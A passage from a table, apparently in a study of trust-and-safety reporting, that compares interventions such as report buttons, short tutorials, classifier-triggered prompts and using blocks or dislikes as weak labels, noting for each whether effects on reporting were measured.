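| Button for suspicious emails | Unmeasured, because nobody had a harder button | No, but a second filter handled most of them | Unmeasured |
| Short tutorials | Yes, from 4% of people to between 9% and 23% | Unclear, because there were too few to compare | Unmeasured |
| One tap first, details later | Unmeasured; the tutorial trial suggests up to a third more | Unmeasured; the tutorial trial suggests not | Unmeasured |
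| Asking what happened | Probably; 50% more actionable reports (company figure) | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Guidelines | Unmeasured; no change in stated willingness to flag | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Text box | Unmeasured; no change in stated willingness to flag | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Questions from an AI assistant | Unmeasured; seven people found it easier for app feedback | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
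| Prompt triggered by a classifier | Probably; 46% more reports (company figure) | Unmeasured | Unmeasured; could widen it for harms the classifier misses |
| Blocking and reporting together | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured; plausible for private messages |
| Dislikes as weak labels | Far more dislikes than reports | No, if most content is harmless | Unmeasured |
| Blocks as weak labels | More blocks than reports in surveys | Unmeasured; several independent blocks should help | Unmeasured |
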